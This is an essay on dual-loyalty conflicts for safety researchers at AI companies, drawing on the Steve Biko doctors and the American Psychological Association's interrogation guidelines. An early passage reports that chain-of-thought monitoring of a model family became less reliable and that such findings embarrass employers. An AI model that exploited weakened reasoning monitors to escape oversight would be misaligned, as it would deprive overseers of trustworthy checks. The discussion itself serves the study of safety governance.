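# Dual loyalty conflicts for safety staff inside AI companies

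## What dual loyalty is, and why it arises for AI safety staff

A professional has dual loyalty when they owe duties both to the people their work should protect and to an employer or state whose interests may differ. Doctors in armies, prisons and factories have long been in this position, and safety staff at AI companies arguably are too. These staff test models for danger, research alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend), write safety reports, investigate incidents or advise on release.

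Many safety checks depend on reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, for signs of misbehaviour. One finding from 2026 was that such reading had become less reliable in OpenAI's Astra-class models. Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at the company, worked on finding out why, as Korbak, Wang and Balesni recount in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. A result like that is commercially bad for the employer because it is a reason to delay a launch or to tell customers that the new model is harder to supervise than the old one. By mid-September, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) were discussing the problem publicly in *AISN #81*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, alongside the release of GPT-6 Astra. But there is usually a period when everyone who knows of such a result is paid by the company it embarrasses.

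### The definition and its limits

Dual loyalty is a term from medical ethics. Later writers tend to start from the definition in Physicians for Human Rights' *Dual Loyalty & Human Rights In Health Professional Practice* (2002). The American organisation drew up these guidelines with the University of Cape Town, after South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission had documented how health professionals took part in abuses under apartheid or kept quiet about them. The guidelines define dual loyalty as a conflict between a clinician's professional duties to a patient and obligations, "express or implied, real or perceived", to someone else, such as an employer, an insurance company or a government.

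A teaching page, Physicians for Human Rights' *Dual Loyalty*, explains those adjectives through an army doctor whose unit is under attack and whose commander wants wounded men back in the line. If the commander orders the doctor to clear them, the pressure is express. If he keeps mentioning how many enemy soldiers there are, it is implied. Even if he says nothing, the doctor may feel responsible for getting the men back to the fighting. This last kind of pressure carries over most easily to an office. A safety researcher might soften a paragraph because colleagues have worked on the launch for a year, even though nobody asked for the change.

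The guidelines group dual loyalty cases by the purpose of the outside demand, which may be public health, a non-medical end such as state security, or the evaluation of individuals for courts and benefit offices. They also list six kinds of conduct that can violate a patient's rights: using medical skill to inflict harm, bending professional judgement to suit the third party, withholding treatment or information, passing on confidences, carrying out evaluations that make abuse easier, and staying silent about known abuse. An AI company could plausibly draw its staff into bending their judgement, withholding information or staying silent, none of which requires a patient.

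Dual loyalty is not in itself misconduct. A doctor assessing a disability claim may well reach a finding that hurts the claimant, and most people accept that because somebody has to settle the claim on honest evidence. Physicians for Human Rights also accepts it, as long as the interests are balanced in a way that is fair, open and consistent with human rights.

Dual loyalty is also different from a conflict of interest, though the two are often confused. A committee of the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, defined a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. The standard example is a doctor who owns shares in a drug company. The doctor has no duty to the shares, and selling them ends the problem. An army doctor can't resolve a dual loyalty this way. The men in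 the unit may die if too few of them fight, and the doctor swore an oath as an officer, so both claims on the doctor are genuine. (Some ethicists conclude that doctors should not be soldiers at all.) A prison doctor with no financial stake in any finding still has a dual loyalty. AI safety staff commonly have both problems, and a remedy for the financial one would leave the dual loyalty in place.

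A dual loyalty conflict differs from a disagreement with a manager because it involves a third party to whom the professional owes something, and who would have a fair complaint if the professional gave way. An engineer who thinks a release date is foolish, loses the argument and goes back to work has wronged no one. The distinction is clear enough when a factory doctor leaves a lung disease out of a worker's report. It is harder to make with AI, because two competent researchers can look at the same test result and disagree about whether it puts anyone in danger.

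### Closed institutions and secrecy

Physicians for Human Rights found that violations arising from dual loyalty occur most often in closed settings such as prisons and detention facilities, where the health professional's role is often ambiguous, sometimes on purpose. This is partly because a doctor who works full time inside a prison absorbs its outlook and loses touch with colleagues who might say that something is wrong. This can happen even when the doctor formally reports to a health ministry. A doctor who resists often gets little support from the profession. The Carnegie Council's *Conflicting Interests* (2001) makes the same point about staff who work with prisoners and refugees.

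Secrecy also makes things worse by preventing others from checking what happened. Until 1992, health professionals in Russia who treated people involved in nuclear weapons research or testing could not record radiation sickness in their patients' medical histories. Without a record, later doctors could not object to the treatment and patients could not claim compensation for the injury. One physician in a former Soviet republic, afraid of reprisals for reporting torture, left the signs of abuse out of the official file and kept a second, unofficial file for when the repression eased.

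An AI company resembles a prison in who holds the information, although its staff are free to leave and many could find another well-paid job within weeks. Outsiders cannot test a model that the company has not released, and the results of internal tests are commercial secrets until the company publishes them. Korbak and colleagues write that safety staff "see risks before anyone else". OpenAI had just dismissed the three of them when they wrote this, which gave them a strong reason to stress their own importance, but the claim follows fairly directly from safety staff running the tests. The habit of checking with the employer can also begin early. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a post partly about safety-minded people working at AI companies, mentions sharing the text with both employers' communications staff before publication. That may have been only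 courtesy, and Carlsmith adds that the views are personal.

The 2002 guidelines cover commercial secrecy in their chapter on workplace doctors. Companies often cite secrecy to avoid disclosing hazards, which the working group thought unjustified because describing a hazard seldom reveals proprietary information. Even when it does, preventing disease should come first. The doctor should press management to fix the hazard and, if that fails, report it to an outside body that can act. The same duty covers hazards to workers' families and neighbouring communities. This is probably the medical rule closest to the situation of AI safety staff, and it assumes there is an outside body that can understand the warning and act on it.

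### The work, the reporting line and the pay

The letter by Korbak and colleagues gives a fair picture of the job. Korbak studied how far chains of thought can be monitored and helped write OpenAI's safety strategy. Jasmine Wang co-led the work on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. Mikita Balesni worked on alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Two of them also helped investigate an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with Korbak as the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Much of this work is closer to a factory inspector's than to a product engineer's, but safety staff are employed by the company whose systems they check.

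The Next Web's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) describes a July 2026 reorganisation that made OpenAI's safety teams report to Mia Glaese, whose new title is VP of Research and Safety. This was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research lead, and the company had closed three earlier safety teams since May 2024. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the change would give safety "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product.

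A separate safety team may learn of a problem too late to fix it easily, while a team inside the research group has to report problems to someone who is also responsible for the research. Company medicine has faced the same choice. At a 2008 workshop recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *Military Medical Ethics*, Myron Harrison of ExxonMobil observed that doctors in large firms typically report to another doctor, which insulates them somewhat from business priorities, whereas doctors in small firms often report to executives responsible for profit. For high-risk settings, Physicians for Human Rights proposed two stronger protections, neither of which OpenAI's arrangement provides: that professionals not report to the people under whose authority the harm might occur, and that their salary come from somewhere else.

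Salary is only part of what ties AI staff to the company's fortunes. Many also hold its shares, and at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, the sums have grown very fast. In February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026), the company was arranging for some employees to sell shares at a valuation of at least $350 billion. It listed on the stock market in November. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, puts its value at the end of the first day at about $1.76 trillion, five times the February figure, and reports that it then slipped towards $1 trillion. (The price of a single share will have risen by less, since part of the increase is money from new investors.)

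If a safety researcher holds $2 million in shares, a finding that lowers the share price by 5 per cent costs that researcher $100,000, and costs colleagues in proportion to their holdings. Few findings move a share price that much, and a shareholder who thinks ten years ahead has good reason to want to avoid disasters. It is hard to tell from outside how far such holdings affect anyone's judgement. Promising to give the money away doesn't entirely remove the incentive, because a higher share price still means more for the causes the shareholder favours. Anthropic's seven co-founders, for example, hold about 240 million shares each and have promised to give away most of their wealth, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Shares also bring some power. Mowshowitz's reading, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), is that the founders and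 employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body of trustees that Anthropic set up to keep it to its public mission.

### Where the comparison with medicine is weakest

A doctor's patient can ask questions, refuse treatment and sue, and the World Medical Association's pledge ranks the doctor's duties by putting that patient's health first. AI safety staff instead protect some mixture of users, bystanders and people not yet born, none of whom knows that a particular researcher exists. The 2002 working group faced a similar difficulty with public health work, which it left out of its scope because that work involves no clinical relationship. A looser definition, which Schmitz quotes in *Just War and the Virtuous Physician*, is "the existence of simultaneous obligations which might come into conflict with each other". It fits AI safety staff but does not rank those obligations.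 A company can also claim to serve the same people as the safety researcher by saying that the public gains from its products, as a spokesperson did in telling Nolan that Anthropic means to keep humans at the centre while "maximizing the benefits for humanity".

Doctors also have a licence, which AI researchers lack. Physicians for Human Rights describes professional standing as a social pact in which society gives the professional status and power in exchange for a guarantee of certain standards. Doctors who breach those standards can lose their licence, but they can also cite that risk when refusing a commander or a manager: "I would be struck off for that." An AI researcher can appeal to conscience, or to one of several codes that might apply, but no licensing body backs the appeal. Licensing is a limited safeguard, however. Licensing bodies in the United States declined to discipline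 doctors who took part in executions, and when critics pressed the matter in Illinois, the state legislature declared that such participation was not the practice of medicine, which put it outside the licensing agency's authority.

The difference that causes the most trouble is that AI safety researchers don't agree on what counts as safe practice. Any competent doctor can see that a report that omits a fracture is a bad one, but AI safety researchers disagree about whether whole companies are acting safely. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed", while Anthropic's own safety staff presumably believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, traces the split to disagreement about how hard the technical problem is. If careful work with roughly today's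 methods can solve it, Anthropic looks good, but if not, no company does. So an employer who overrules a safety researcher can often honestly say that they had a difference of opinion. That reply is harder to make when the dispute is about whether a test took place, what it found, or whether the result appears in the safety report.

### Five questions for any case

Comparing a prison doctor with an AI researcher requires knowing to whom each owed the duty, who could dismiss them, and who decided whether anyone else would read their findings. It also requires knowing which code applied, who enforced it, and what happened to anyone who refused.

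All five questions matter, because a bad answer to one can make a good answer to another worthless. In an American example from a presentation published by the World Medical Association (2019), a primary care doctor deployed in Afghanistan was ordered to examine male detainees before their interrogation. Many Muslim men would find an examination by a woman deeply humiliating, and she refused. Her formal position was strong, since the association holds that medical ethics are the same in war as in peace. But her superiors threatened her with a court martial. She had a young daughter and faced a possible two years in jail, and she did the examinations.

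Cases like hers are recorded because something went wrong. The death in police custody of Steve Biko, the South African activist, is well known to people who write about dual loyalty, but there is no inquiry when a factory doctor persuades a manager to fix the ventilation. The known cases are therefore poor evidence of how often these conflicts end badly, and they probably make the conflicts look rarer than they are. Physicians for Human Rights called the problem "little recognized and rarely discussed" and were surprised at how little guidance existed even in the military. Six years later, in *Dual Loyalty of Physicians in the Military and in Civilian Life*, Benatar and Upshur (2008) still thought that people greatly underestimated the problem's extent and that scholars had hardly studied it.

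The quiet version appears in interviews. In *Forensic mental health professionals' perceptions of their dual loyalty conflict*, clinicians who treat people under court order looked at a triangle whose corners were the patient, the health system and the justice system, and said where they stood. One, a manager, chose the middle, "committed to all three." Several treated the conflict as an ordinary part of the job.

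## The doctors who examined Steve Biko

On the morning of 7 September 1977, Colonel Goosen, who headed the security police in the Eastern Cape, sent for a doctor because his prisoner Steve Biko seemed to have had a stroke. Biko was a former medical student who had founded South Africa's Black Consciousness Movement. The police had held him since 19 August under the Terrorism Act, which let them detain him indefinitely, and had started interrogating him in Port Elizabeth on 6 September. He died of a head injury on 12 September.

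Ivor Lang and his superior, Benjamin Tucker, were responsible for Biko's care for most of that time. Both were district surgeons, general practitioners whose duties included looking after prisoners. They worked for the Department of Health, not the police, and had a legal duty to treat detainees and record their condition. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *TRC Final Report* adds that district surgeons also came under great pressure to support the police for reasons of "national security".

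### 7 to 12 September 1977

Lang found Biko lying on a mat in an office, manacled to a metal grille. According to *Steve Biko and South African Medical Community* (Rayner, 1987), Lang noted a cut and swollen upper lip, a bruise on the chest, ring marks around both wrists, and swollen hands, feet and ankles. Biko staggered when he walked and slurred his words. Goosen asked for a certificate, and Lang wrote that he had found "no evidence of any abnormality or pathology". He wrote that he had examined Biko because Biko refused to speak, and did not mention the suspected stroke.

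The next day Lang came back with Tucker. Biko was still in chains, his bedding was wet with urine, and he complained of pain in his head and back. When Tucker stroked the sole of Biko's foot, the big toe seemed to turn up instead of down, which in an adult suggests damage to the nervous system. Neither doctor told the police to change the bedding, but they arranged for a specialist, Colin Hersch, to examine Biko that night at a prison hospital. Hersch found the same abnormal reflex, this time clearly, and the spinal fluid he drew on 9 September contained blood.

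A neurosurgeon, Keeley, gave an opinion by telephone on 10 September. *The Doctors* (Bernstein, 1978) reproduces testimony in which Lang said Keeley saw no evidence of brain damage, while Hersch said Keeley agreed that there was some. Keeley advised keeping Biko under observation, which by Lang's own account meant a daily examination by a doctor. Lang then made two false statements in the hospital record: that he and Hersch had found no pathology, and that the spinal fluid test was normal. Biko went back to a police cell, where he lay on a mat on the cement floor.

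On the afternoon of 11 September a warder found Biko collapsed, glassy-eyed and frothing at the mouth. Tucker examined him for about five minutes, did not repeat the reflex test, and suggested moving him to a hospital in Port Elizabeth. Goosen refused. Tucker then agreed that the police could drive Biko to Pretoria. *Dual Loyalties, Human Rights Violations, and Physician Complicity in Apartheid South Africa* (Moodley and Kling, 2015) gives the journey as 1,100 kilometres and twelve hours. Tucker asked for a soft mattress and understood that the vehicle would be a minibus, but he didn't check either. The police laid Biko, naked, handcuffed and barely conscious, on cell mats in the back of a Land Rover. No doctor, nurse or medical records went with him. The district surgeon in Pretoria knew only that the patient was refusing food, so he put up a drip and gave a vitamin injection. Biko died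 that night on the floor, unattended.

### Deference without an order

Nobody at the inquest produced an order to falsify a record. Goosen did ask for the certificate, and told the court that it suited his purposes completely. Otherwise, he mostly gave the doctors his account of Biko. He said that Biko had studied medicine for four years, had shown similar symptoms during an earlier detention, and had gone into a rage and attacked an officer with a chair. This account suggested that Biko was faking his symptoms and offered an explanation for his injuries. Sydney Kentridge, who represented the family, produced a telex in which Goosen had told police headquarters of an injury "inflicted on Mr. Biko at 0700 hours on September 7", but the doctors said Goosen never mentioned a blow to the head to any of them.

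The doctors could have asked Biko how he was injured. Lang admitted that a head injury was "uppermost in my mind" the moment he saw Biko's lip, yet he never asked about the cause. Tucker said that when a patient has a cut on the head, he is interested in treating it, not in where it came from. Kentridge asked why a doctor would not put a question in that situation, and Tucker answered, "I would say no you don't." There was noise in the courtroom, and the magistrate adjourned for five minutes. When the court resumed, Tucker withdrew the answer and said that the security police had always given him all the cooperation he needed.

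Both doctors deferred to Goosen on whether Biko could go to a hospital. "You cannot buck the security branch," Lang told the court. But he conceded that he had never told Goosen that Biko was sick and needed treatment, and he believed Goosen would have allowed a hospital if a doctor had reported a definite illness. Neither doctor pressed Goosen, so it is hard to know how firm his opposition was. Kentridge then asked Lang whether, if a holidaymaker's child had the same symptoms, he would have let the parents drive it 700 miles to Pretoria. Lang replied that he would have insisted on a hospital immediately. I find this the most damaging part of the testimony, because it rules out ignorance as an explanation.

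Kentridge was harsher, accusing the doctors of joining the police in a "conspiracy of silence". Some evidence supports him. Courts relied heavily on district surgeons' findings, so if Biko had lived to complain of an assault, Lang's certificate would have made him look like a liar. The doctors' first legal consultation after the death was with the lawyer who represented the police. However, men intent on a cover-up would probably not have called in a specialist. Deference probably explains the doctors' conduct in the first two days better than collusion does, but it is a weaker excuse for the hospital record of 10 September, which Lang wrote after blood was found in Biko's spinal fluid.

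Moodley and Kling quote Tucker's later explanation that he had become "too closely identified with the interest of the organs of the State", and especially with the police, whom he dealt with almost every day. He had a motive to sound contrite, since he had lost his licence by then and eventually got it back. Still, the explanation fits what he said at the inquest, when he had strong reason to hide it. A comparable moment at an AI company might be a product manager telling a researcher, after they have worked together for two years, that an alarming test result is probably an artefact.

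### The medical council and the court

The inquest magistrate held nobody responsible for the death, but sent the evidence about the doctors to the South African Medical and Dental Council, the licensing body for both professions. A 1974 Act required courts to do this when they saw apparent professional misconduct. The High Court reopened the inquest in August 2026 (Thomas, 2026, *How in August, Steve Biko’s murder inquest re-opened*), but a judge postponed it indefinitely on 9 September at the family's request (Blaauw, 2026, *Biko family welcomes indefinite inquest postponement ‘with heavy hearts’*).

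The council took two and a half years to respond. Its inquiry committee found no case to answer, and on 17 June 1980 the full council decided not to discipline the doctors. The Christian Science Monitor covered the decision at the time in *S. Africa doctors absolved of role in Biko death*. Professor Gordon, a pathologist who had advised the magistrate, said that no one on the bench, himself included, had ever doubted that there was a case against Lang and Tucker.

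Critics then turned to the Medical Association of South Africa, a voluntary body that could punish members only by expelling them. Thirty-eight members asked it to consider whether Tucker was fit to belong (Lang was not a member). Tucker's local branch rejected the charge after two weeks, and in August 1980 the national executive accepted the branch's decision. The executive admitted that Biko's care had probably fallen short of the World Medical Association's guidelines on the treatment of prisoners, but blamed the laws under which prison doctors worked. It also defended the council's good faith and complained that the critics relied on biased newspaper reports. Critics later accused the American Psychological Association of similarly protecting its members over interrogations.

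Several prominent members resigned, and the association appointed a committee to re-examine the case. The police would not let the committee see the cell, and Lang and Tucker took no part, reportedly because the health department had forbidden it. The committee still openly disagreed with the council in its June 1981 report. This encouraged two groups of doctors to file new complaints in early 1982. One group attached sixteen earlier cases in which the council had punished similar conduct. The council replied in 1983 that it had seen "no new material evidence".

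That was true, but it assumed that the council had judged the old evidence properly. Yosuf Veriava and other doctors asked the Supreme Court in Pretoria to decide whether it had. In *Veriava and Others v President, South African Medical and Dental Council*, the court ruled in their favour on 30 January 1985 (South African History Online, *The Pretoria Supreme Court orders for an inquiry into the doctors' treatment*, 2012). The judge found that the inquest record did disclose apparent misconduct, such as Lang's false certificate, and that the council had misdirected itself. He also held that Veriava and the other applicants had the right to sue, although none of them was related to Biko, because Parliament had meant the 1974 Act to protect the profession's reputation as well as the public. The court set aside the 1983 decisions and ordered a disciplinary hearing.

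The council held the hearing over four days in July 1985. It found Lang guilty of improper conduct on five counts, including the incorrect certificate and the failure to look into a possible head injury, and gave him a caution and a reprimand. It found Tucker guilty of improper and disgraceful conduct on three counts, two of which concerned the drive to Pretoria. His penalty was a three-month suspension that would take effect only if he offended again within two years. In October, after critics called the penalties "pathetically inadequate", the council struck Tucker off the medical register. (The Truth and Reconciliation Commission attributes the suspended penalty to Lang, apparently by mistake, since Rayner and the journal account by Moodley and Kling both say he was cautioned and reprimanded.) Lang stayed at the health department, which promoted him to Tucker's old job.

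### Why the council did not act

The council had the power to act sooner. It could investigate, hold hearings and end careers, and a magistrate had already referred the case to it. It was also reasonably independent, at least formally. Doctors and other health professionals funded it, and the health minister appointed only ten of its thirty-four members, although he could overrule its decisions. The council's successor told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission that the council had never been an organ of state.

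The same body attributed the change between 1980 and 1985 to new members taking office. The commissioners doubted this because they thought a disciplinary body should apply its standards consistently. New members may help explain why the council struck Tucker off, but it held the hearing because the court had ordered one. Len Becker, a former president of the council, was franker with the commission. The Mail & Guardian reported that he admitted to "apathy", which he put down to the milieu in which the council worked, and denied that the state had intervened.

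The council's treatment of another doctor, Aubrey Mokoape, supports Becker's account. Police had beaten Mokoape, an opponent of apartheid, and held him in solitary confinement, and he had then served six years in prison under the Terrorism Act. The council opened proceedings against him over the conviction alone, the first time it had used a political conviction in this way, and dropped them only when his lawyers raised technical objections. Its members evidently could act when they thought a doctor had wronged the state. In the case of Lang and Tucker, they seem to have shared the two doctors' assumption that security came first, and for several years they faced few consequences for deciding to do nothing.

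Pressure from abroad also played a part. In 1981 the British Medical Association and several other associations left the World Medical Association in protest at the South African association's membership. Unlike the court, however, foreign doctors had no power to order a hearing.

### The health hearings and the 2002 guidelines

In the late 1990s the Truth and Reconciliation Commission held hearings on the whole health sector. It found that the council had failed in its statutory duty until the court intervened, and that district surgeons, "with few exceptions", had failed to record evidence of torture or had done nothing to stop it. It also blamed their employers, including the health department, for giving them too little training, support and ethical guidance. The council's executive committee sent a written apology for not taking "firmer steps".

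The commission called for standards of conduct, institutional arrangements and training to deal with dual loyalty. This led to the 2002 guidelines, whose working group met in Durban in November 2000. Veriava attended, as did Wendy Orr, who had joined the Port Elizabeth district surgeons' office in 1985 and was one of the few to resist the abuse of detainees. She later led the subgroup on prisons. In the guidelines, Physicians for Human Rights and its partners trace the worst abuses to a "lethal combination" of vulnerable professionals and institutions that neither supervise nor support them.

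They propose much more than the separate salary and reporting line. Employment contracts should put ethical duties above any secrecy clause, and should not gag professionals or threaten them with retaliation. Staff should rotate out of closed institutions before they start to identify with the institution. An independent ombudsman should take reports and give advice, and a monitoring body should have a legal right to enter closed institutions and see their records. Professional associations should defend members who suffer reprisals, with money if necessary. Licensing bodies should hold military and police doctors to the same standards as other doctors, and international associations should admit only national bodies that have such arrangements.

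The Biko case suggests that some of these proposals would be much more useful than others. The health department already paid Lang and Tucker, and that did not save Biko, which is a reason to be cautious about any scheme for AI safety staff that relies mainly on who pays them. Rotation addresses the problem Tucker described in himself much more directly. An ombudsman would have given him someone other than Goosen to telephone on the afternoon of 11 September, though he would still have had to choose to call. Many of the proposals also need the consent of the governments and employers they would restrain, and the working group conceded that laws protecting whistleblowers had met with "varying degrees of success". The proposals include little about lawsuits like Veriava's, although it was a lawsuit that finally made the council act. Veriava and his colleagues could sue because a statute had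 given the council duties that a court could enforce.

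## Psychologists in interrogations and the ethics rules of their association

Psychologists advised interrogators at Guantánamo Bay, the American naval base in Cuba where the United States has held terrorism suspects since 2002. Unlike Lang and Tucker, who never denied that Biko was their patient, these psychologists could say they had no patients there. The Pentagon agreed, and in 2005 the American Psychological Association, the profession's main body in the United States, ruled that its members could ethically do the work. In 2015, lawyers the association had hired concluded that its officials had shaped the ruling to please the Pentagon.

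### Treating and advising

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the president authorised the CIA to use "enhanced interrogation techniques" such as waterboarding, stress positions and sleep deprivation. The defense secretary approved a similar set for the military, without waterboarding. Hoffman, Carter and colleagues (2015) explain in *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* that the techniques were meant to break a detainee's will so that he would answer questions. Psychologists know more than most people about how a person's will can be broken.

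The military set up Behavioral Science Consultation Teams to advise interrogators. The Senate Armed Services Committee reported in 2008 that the first psychiatrist and psychologist to serve on one arrived at Guantánamo in mid-2002 expecting to treat stressed soldiers, but learned they would be working for the intelligence command instead. Separate medical staff treated the detainees and faced their own conflict over force-feeding hunger strikers. Pentagon policies of 2005 and 2006 formalized this separation by barring anyone treating a detainee from taking part in interrogations, and barring the advisers from treating detainees except in an emergency.

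The argument for the advisers was that they had no patient, and so none of the duties owed to one. Gregg Bloche and Jonathan Marks reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in January 2005 that a senior Pentagon health official had told them a doctor who helps with an interrogation is not acting as a doctor.

Some of this is right. Interrogators should not exploit a phobia that a detainee disclosed to his therapist, and keeping therapy separate from interrogation reduces that risk. People with clinical training also do legitimate work without patients. For example, those who help lawyers pick a jury don't owe the jurors treatment.

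But the argument only removes the duties that come from treating someone. The duty not to use professional skill to injure people doesn't depend on treating them, just as a pharmacist's duty not to poison people isn't limited to customers. The advisers' professional standing was also part of their value. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers told the CIA that causing mental suffering was not torture unless the interrogator intended severe mental pain, and that he could show he lacked this intent by consulting experts. A psychologist's expertise could therefore help protect an interrogator legally, even though the Pentagon held that it created no duties to the person being interrogated.

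Defenders of the advisers also said that a psychologist in the room kept interrogations safe. That may sometimes have been true, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the psychologist owed the detainee nothing. The two jobs were not fully separate either, because the association's 2005 rules let advisers keep reading detainees' medical records, as long as they did not use them to the detriment of a detainee's safety and well-being.

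### The 2002 rule on orders

The association had already weakened its code, for reasons that had little to do with war. In the 1990s its leaders decided that it had been too aggressive in disciplining members, some of whom might sue. They wanted more education and fewer disciplinary cases. In 2000 the association hired Stephen Behnke, a psychologist and lawyer, as ethics director to make this change, and disciplinary cases fell sharply during his tenure.

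A 2002 revision of the ethics code expanded Standard 1.02, which covers conflicts between the code and the law. If a psychologist had tried to resolve such a conflict and failed, they could now obey the law, a court or a military superior without breaching the code. Critics called this the "Nuremberg defense", after the Nazi defendants who pleaded that they had followed orders. Hoffman and his colleagues found that the important changes were drafted before September 2001 and were not meant to help interrogators. Prison, military and forensic psychologists had raised concerns about the old wording, as had private practitioners. Someone raised the Nuremberg problem with association officials during the drafting, but they never followed it up.

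So the clause probably had an innocent origin, but it allowed psychologists to side with their employer when their two duties conflicted and the conflict could not be resolved. Psychiatric News later reported a further amendment that barred using anything in the code to justify violating human rights.

Even without that clause, a determined reader could interpret the code permissively. In 2003 some CIA staff objected that James Mitchell, a contract psychologist who waterboarded detainees, was acting unethically. Melvin Gravitz, a psychologist who had long worked for the agency, wrote an opinion that the code should be "flexibly" interpreted and that psychologists had an "ethical obligation" to protect the nation. Mitchell carried on. Gravitz had treated the second loyalty, to the nation, as part of the code that was supposed to limit it.

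### The 2005 task force

In April 2004 news organisations revealed the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and members began asking the association to take a position. On 30 November the New York Times described a leaked Red Cross report alleging that psychologists at Guantánamo had taken part in coercion "tantamount to torture". Within days the association's executives were discussing a task force. They worried about the press and about a resolution that a human rights group among the members might bring to the Council of Representatives, the association's governing body.

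Staff first suggested ten members, four of them military or Pentagon psychologists. The board invited nominations instead and received 111, about 70 per cent of them for people from outside the military and government. The day before the selection committee met, Debra Dunivin, the Army's lead psychologist supporting interrogations at Guantánamo, gave Behnke a letter with her suggestions. The letter and a binder on the nominees were the only documents the committee had. The committee chose six people with Pentagon ties, five of whom Dunivin had named, while a random draw of ten nominees would have included about three people from the military or government.

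| Member | Position |
|---|---|
| Morgan Banks | Command psychologist, Army Special Operations Command; ran the Army's training in resisting capture and interrogation |
| Larry James | Army colonel; formerly the lead interrogation adviser at Guantánamo |
| Scott Shumate | Head of behavioural science at a Pentagon counter-intelligence unit; formerly CIA |
| Robert Fein | Pentagon contractor in Shumate's unit |
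| Michael Gelles | Psychologist with the Navy's criminal investigators |
| Bryce Lefever | Navy psychologist; former instructor in resisting interrogation |
| Jean Maria Arrigo, Nina Thomas, Michael Wessells | No Pentagon post |
| Olivia Moorehead-Slaughter | Vice-chair of the association's ethics committee; chaired without a vote |

Dunivin's husband, Russ Newman, ran the association's most influential department. He helped plan the task force and attended as an "observer", but he pressed for a result that the public would receive well. Several senior officials knew about the marriage, but none disclosed it or asked him to step aside. When Arrigo suggested inviting the American Medical Association's ethicist as another observer, nobody took up the idea.

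Behnke wrote almost all of the messages that Moorehead-Slaughter posted to the group before it met. One message recommended judging an interrogation by whether it was "safe, legal, ethical and effective", a phrase from a draft Pentagon policy by Banks and Dunivin. Banks thought the phrase allowed stress positions and sleep deprivation in some circumstances.

The task force met for two and a half days in June 2005, and Behnke drafted its report during the meeting. Wessells and Arrigo pushed for specific limits and for definitions based on the Geneva Conventions. An early draft would have barred psychologists from techniques that intentionally caused psychological distress, though with a large loophole. Banks handwrote a replacement that contained no such ban. Lefever also wanted the report to state when a psychologist could deliberately cause pain or distress, although he wanted very different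 limits from Wessells and Arrigo. He gave up when he saw that the association's leaders would not insist on it.

The finished report allowed psychologists to advise on national security interrogations. It barred them from taking part in torture or in cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and said they should try to ensure that methods met Banks's test of being safe, legal, ethical and effective. These limits were weaker than they sound, because Justice Department lawyers had by then confined physical torture to pain of the kind that accompanies organ failure or death, and association officials knew that the government was using a narrow definition. Nothing in the new rules clearly applied to a psychologist who wanted to refuse an order to keep a prisoner awake. The board adopted the report in an emergency session less than a week after it was finished.

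Arrigo had asked beforehand how the association could enforce any rule in a classified setting, where it would never learn of a breach. The president-elect, Gerald Koocher, dismissed the question. After Arrigo criticised the process publicly, a member of the association's board wrote an open letter attributing Arrigo's views partly to a "troubled upbringing", according to the Scientific American commentary *Keep Psychologists out of Interrogations at the Next Guantanamo*.

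### The doctors' rules

Doctors' associations faced the same question at about the same time and answered it differently. In May 2006 the American Psychiatric Association, whose members are medical doctors, told members not to take part directly in interrogating anyone in custody. That ruled out being in the room, suggesting questions, and advising on how to handle a particular detainee. The American Medical Association adopted a similar rule the next month. It also told doctors not to monitor interrogations with the intention of stepping in, so they could not justify monitoring as a way to keep detainees safe. Both associations still let members give general training.

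These rules are easier to follow because they require less judgment. A psychiatrist knows whether he is advising on a named prisoner, but if he has to decide whether a method is "degrading," his commander will already have a legal opinion on it.

Psychiatric News traced the difference to the two disciplines' roots, which is plausible because large branches of psychology don't involve treating anyone. But the psychologists' leaders also had something to gain, because the Pentagon was then deciding how to use both professions. Hoffman and his colleagues found that the association did not want psychologists to lose the lead role to psychiatrists. In June 2006 the Pentagon said it would try to rely on psychologists for this work, so the psychiatrists' strict rule had partly just moved the job to a profession with a looser one.

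### The Hoffman review

The association's board hired David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor at the law firm Sidley Austin, to investigate in November 2014, after a book by the journalist James Risen accused the association of complicity in torture. Six lawyers spent nearly eight months reading more than 50,000 documents and interviewing 148 people. The association opened all its files to them, but they could not compel anyone to talk and had no security clearance, so they learned far more about the association's side than the Pentagon's. The most important evidence was a large store of old emails that the association's staff had happened to keep.

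In their July 2015 report, the lawyers concluded that Behnke, with support from other officials, had "colluded" with Pentagon officials to produce loose guidelines that would constrain interrogators no more than the Pentagon's own rules did. For the next three years he secretly worked with the Pentagon officials to defeat council members' attempts to ban the work at Guantánamo, and he cleared public statements with Banks in advance. He also became a Pentagon contractor, helping train the interrogation advisers.

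The lawyers thought the main motive was to win the Pentagon's favour. The Pentagon employed more psychologists than almost anyone, paid for a great deal of research, and had run a programme that let some psychologists prescribe drugs, a right the profession badly wanted. The association's officials also hoped for better press and did not want to restrict a growing branch of psychology. The emails contained plenty of discussion of these aims and very little of what was right.

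The finding is narrower than the word "collusion" suggests. The lawyers found that association officials had strong reasons to suspect abuse and deliberately avoided learning more, but they found no evidence that officials knew about the programme of enhanced techniques. They also did not find that the association's contacts with the CIA had affected the task force. Physicians for Human Rights made broader claims in its *Preliminary Statement on the Hoffman Report*, saying that officials had advised the CIA on certain torture practices and helped shield the programme from ethical challenge.

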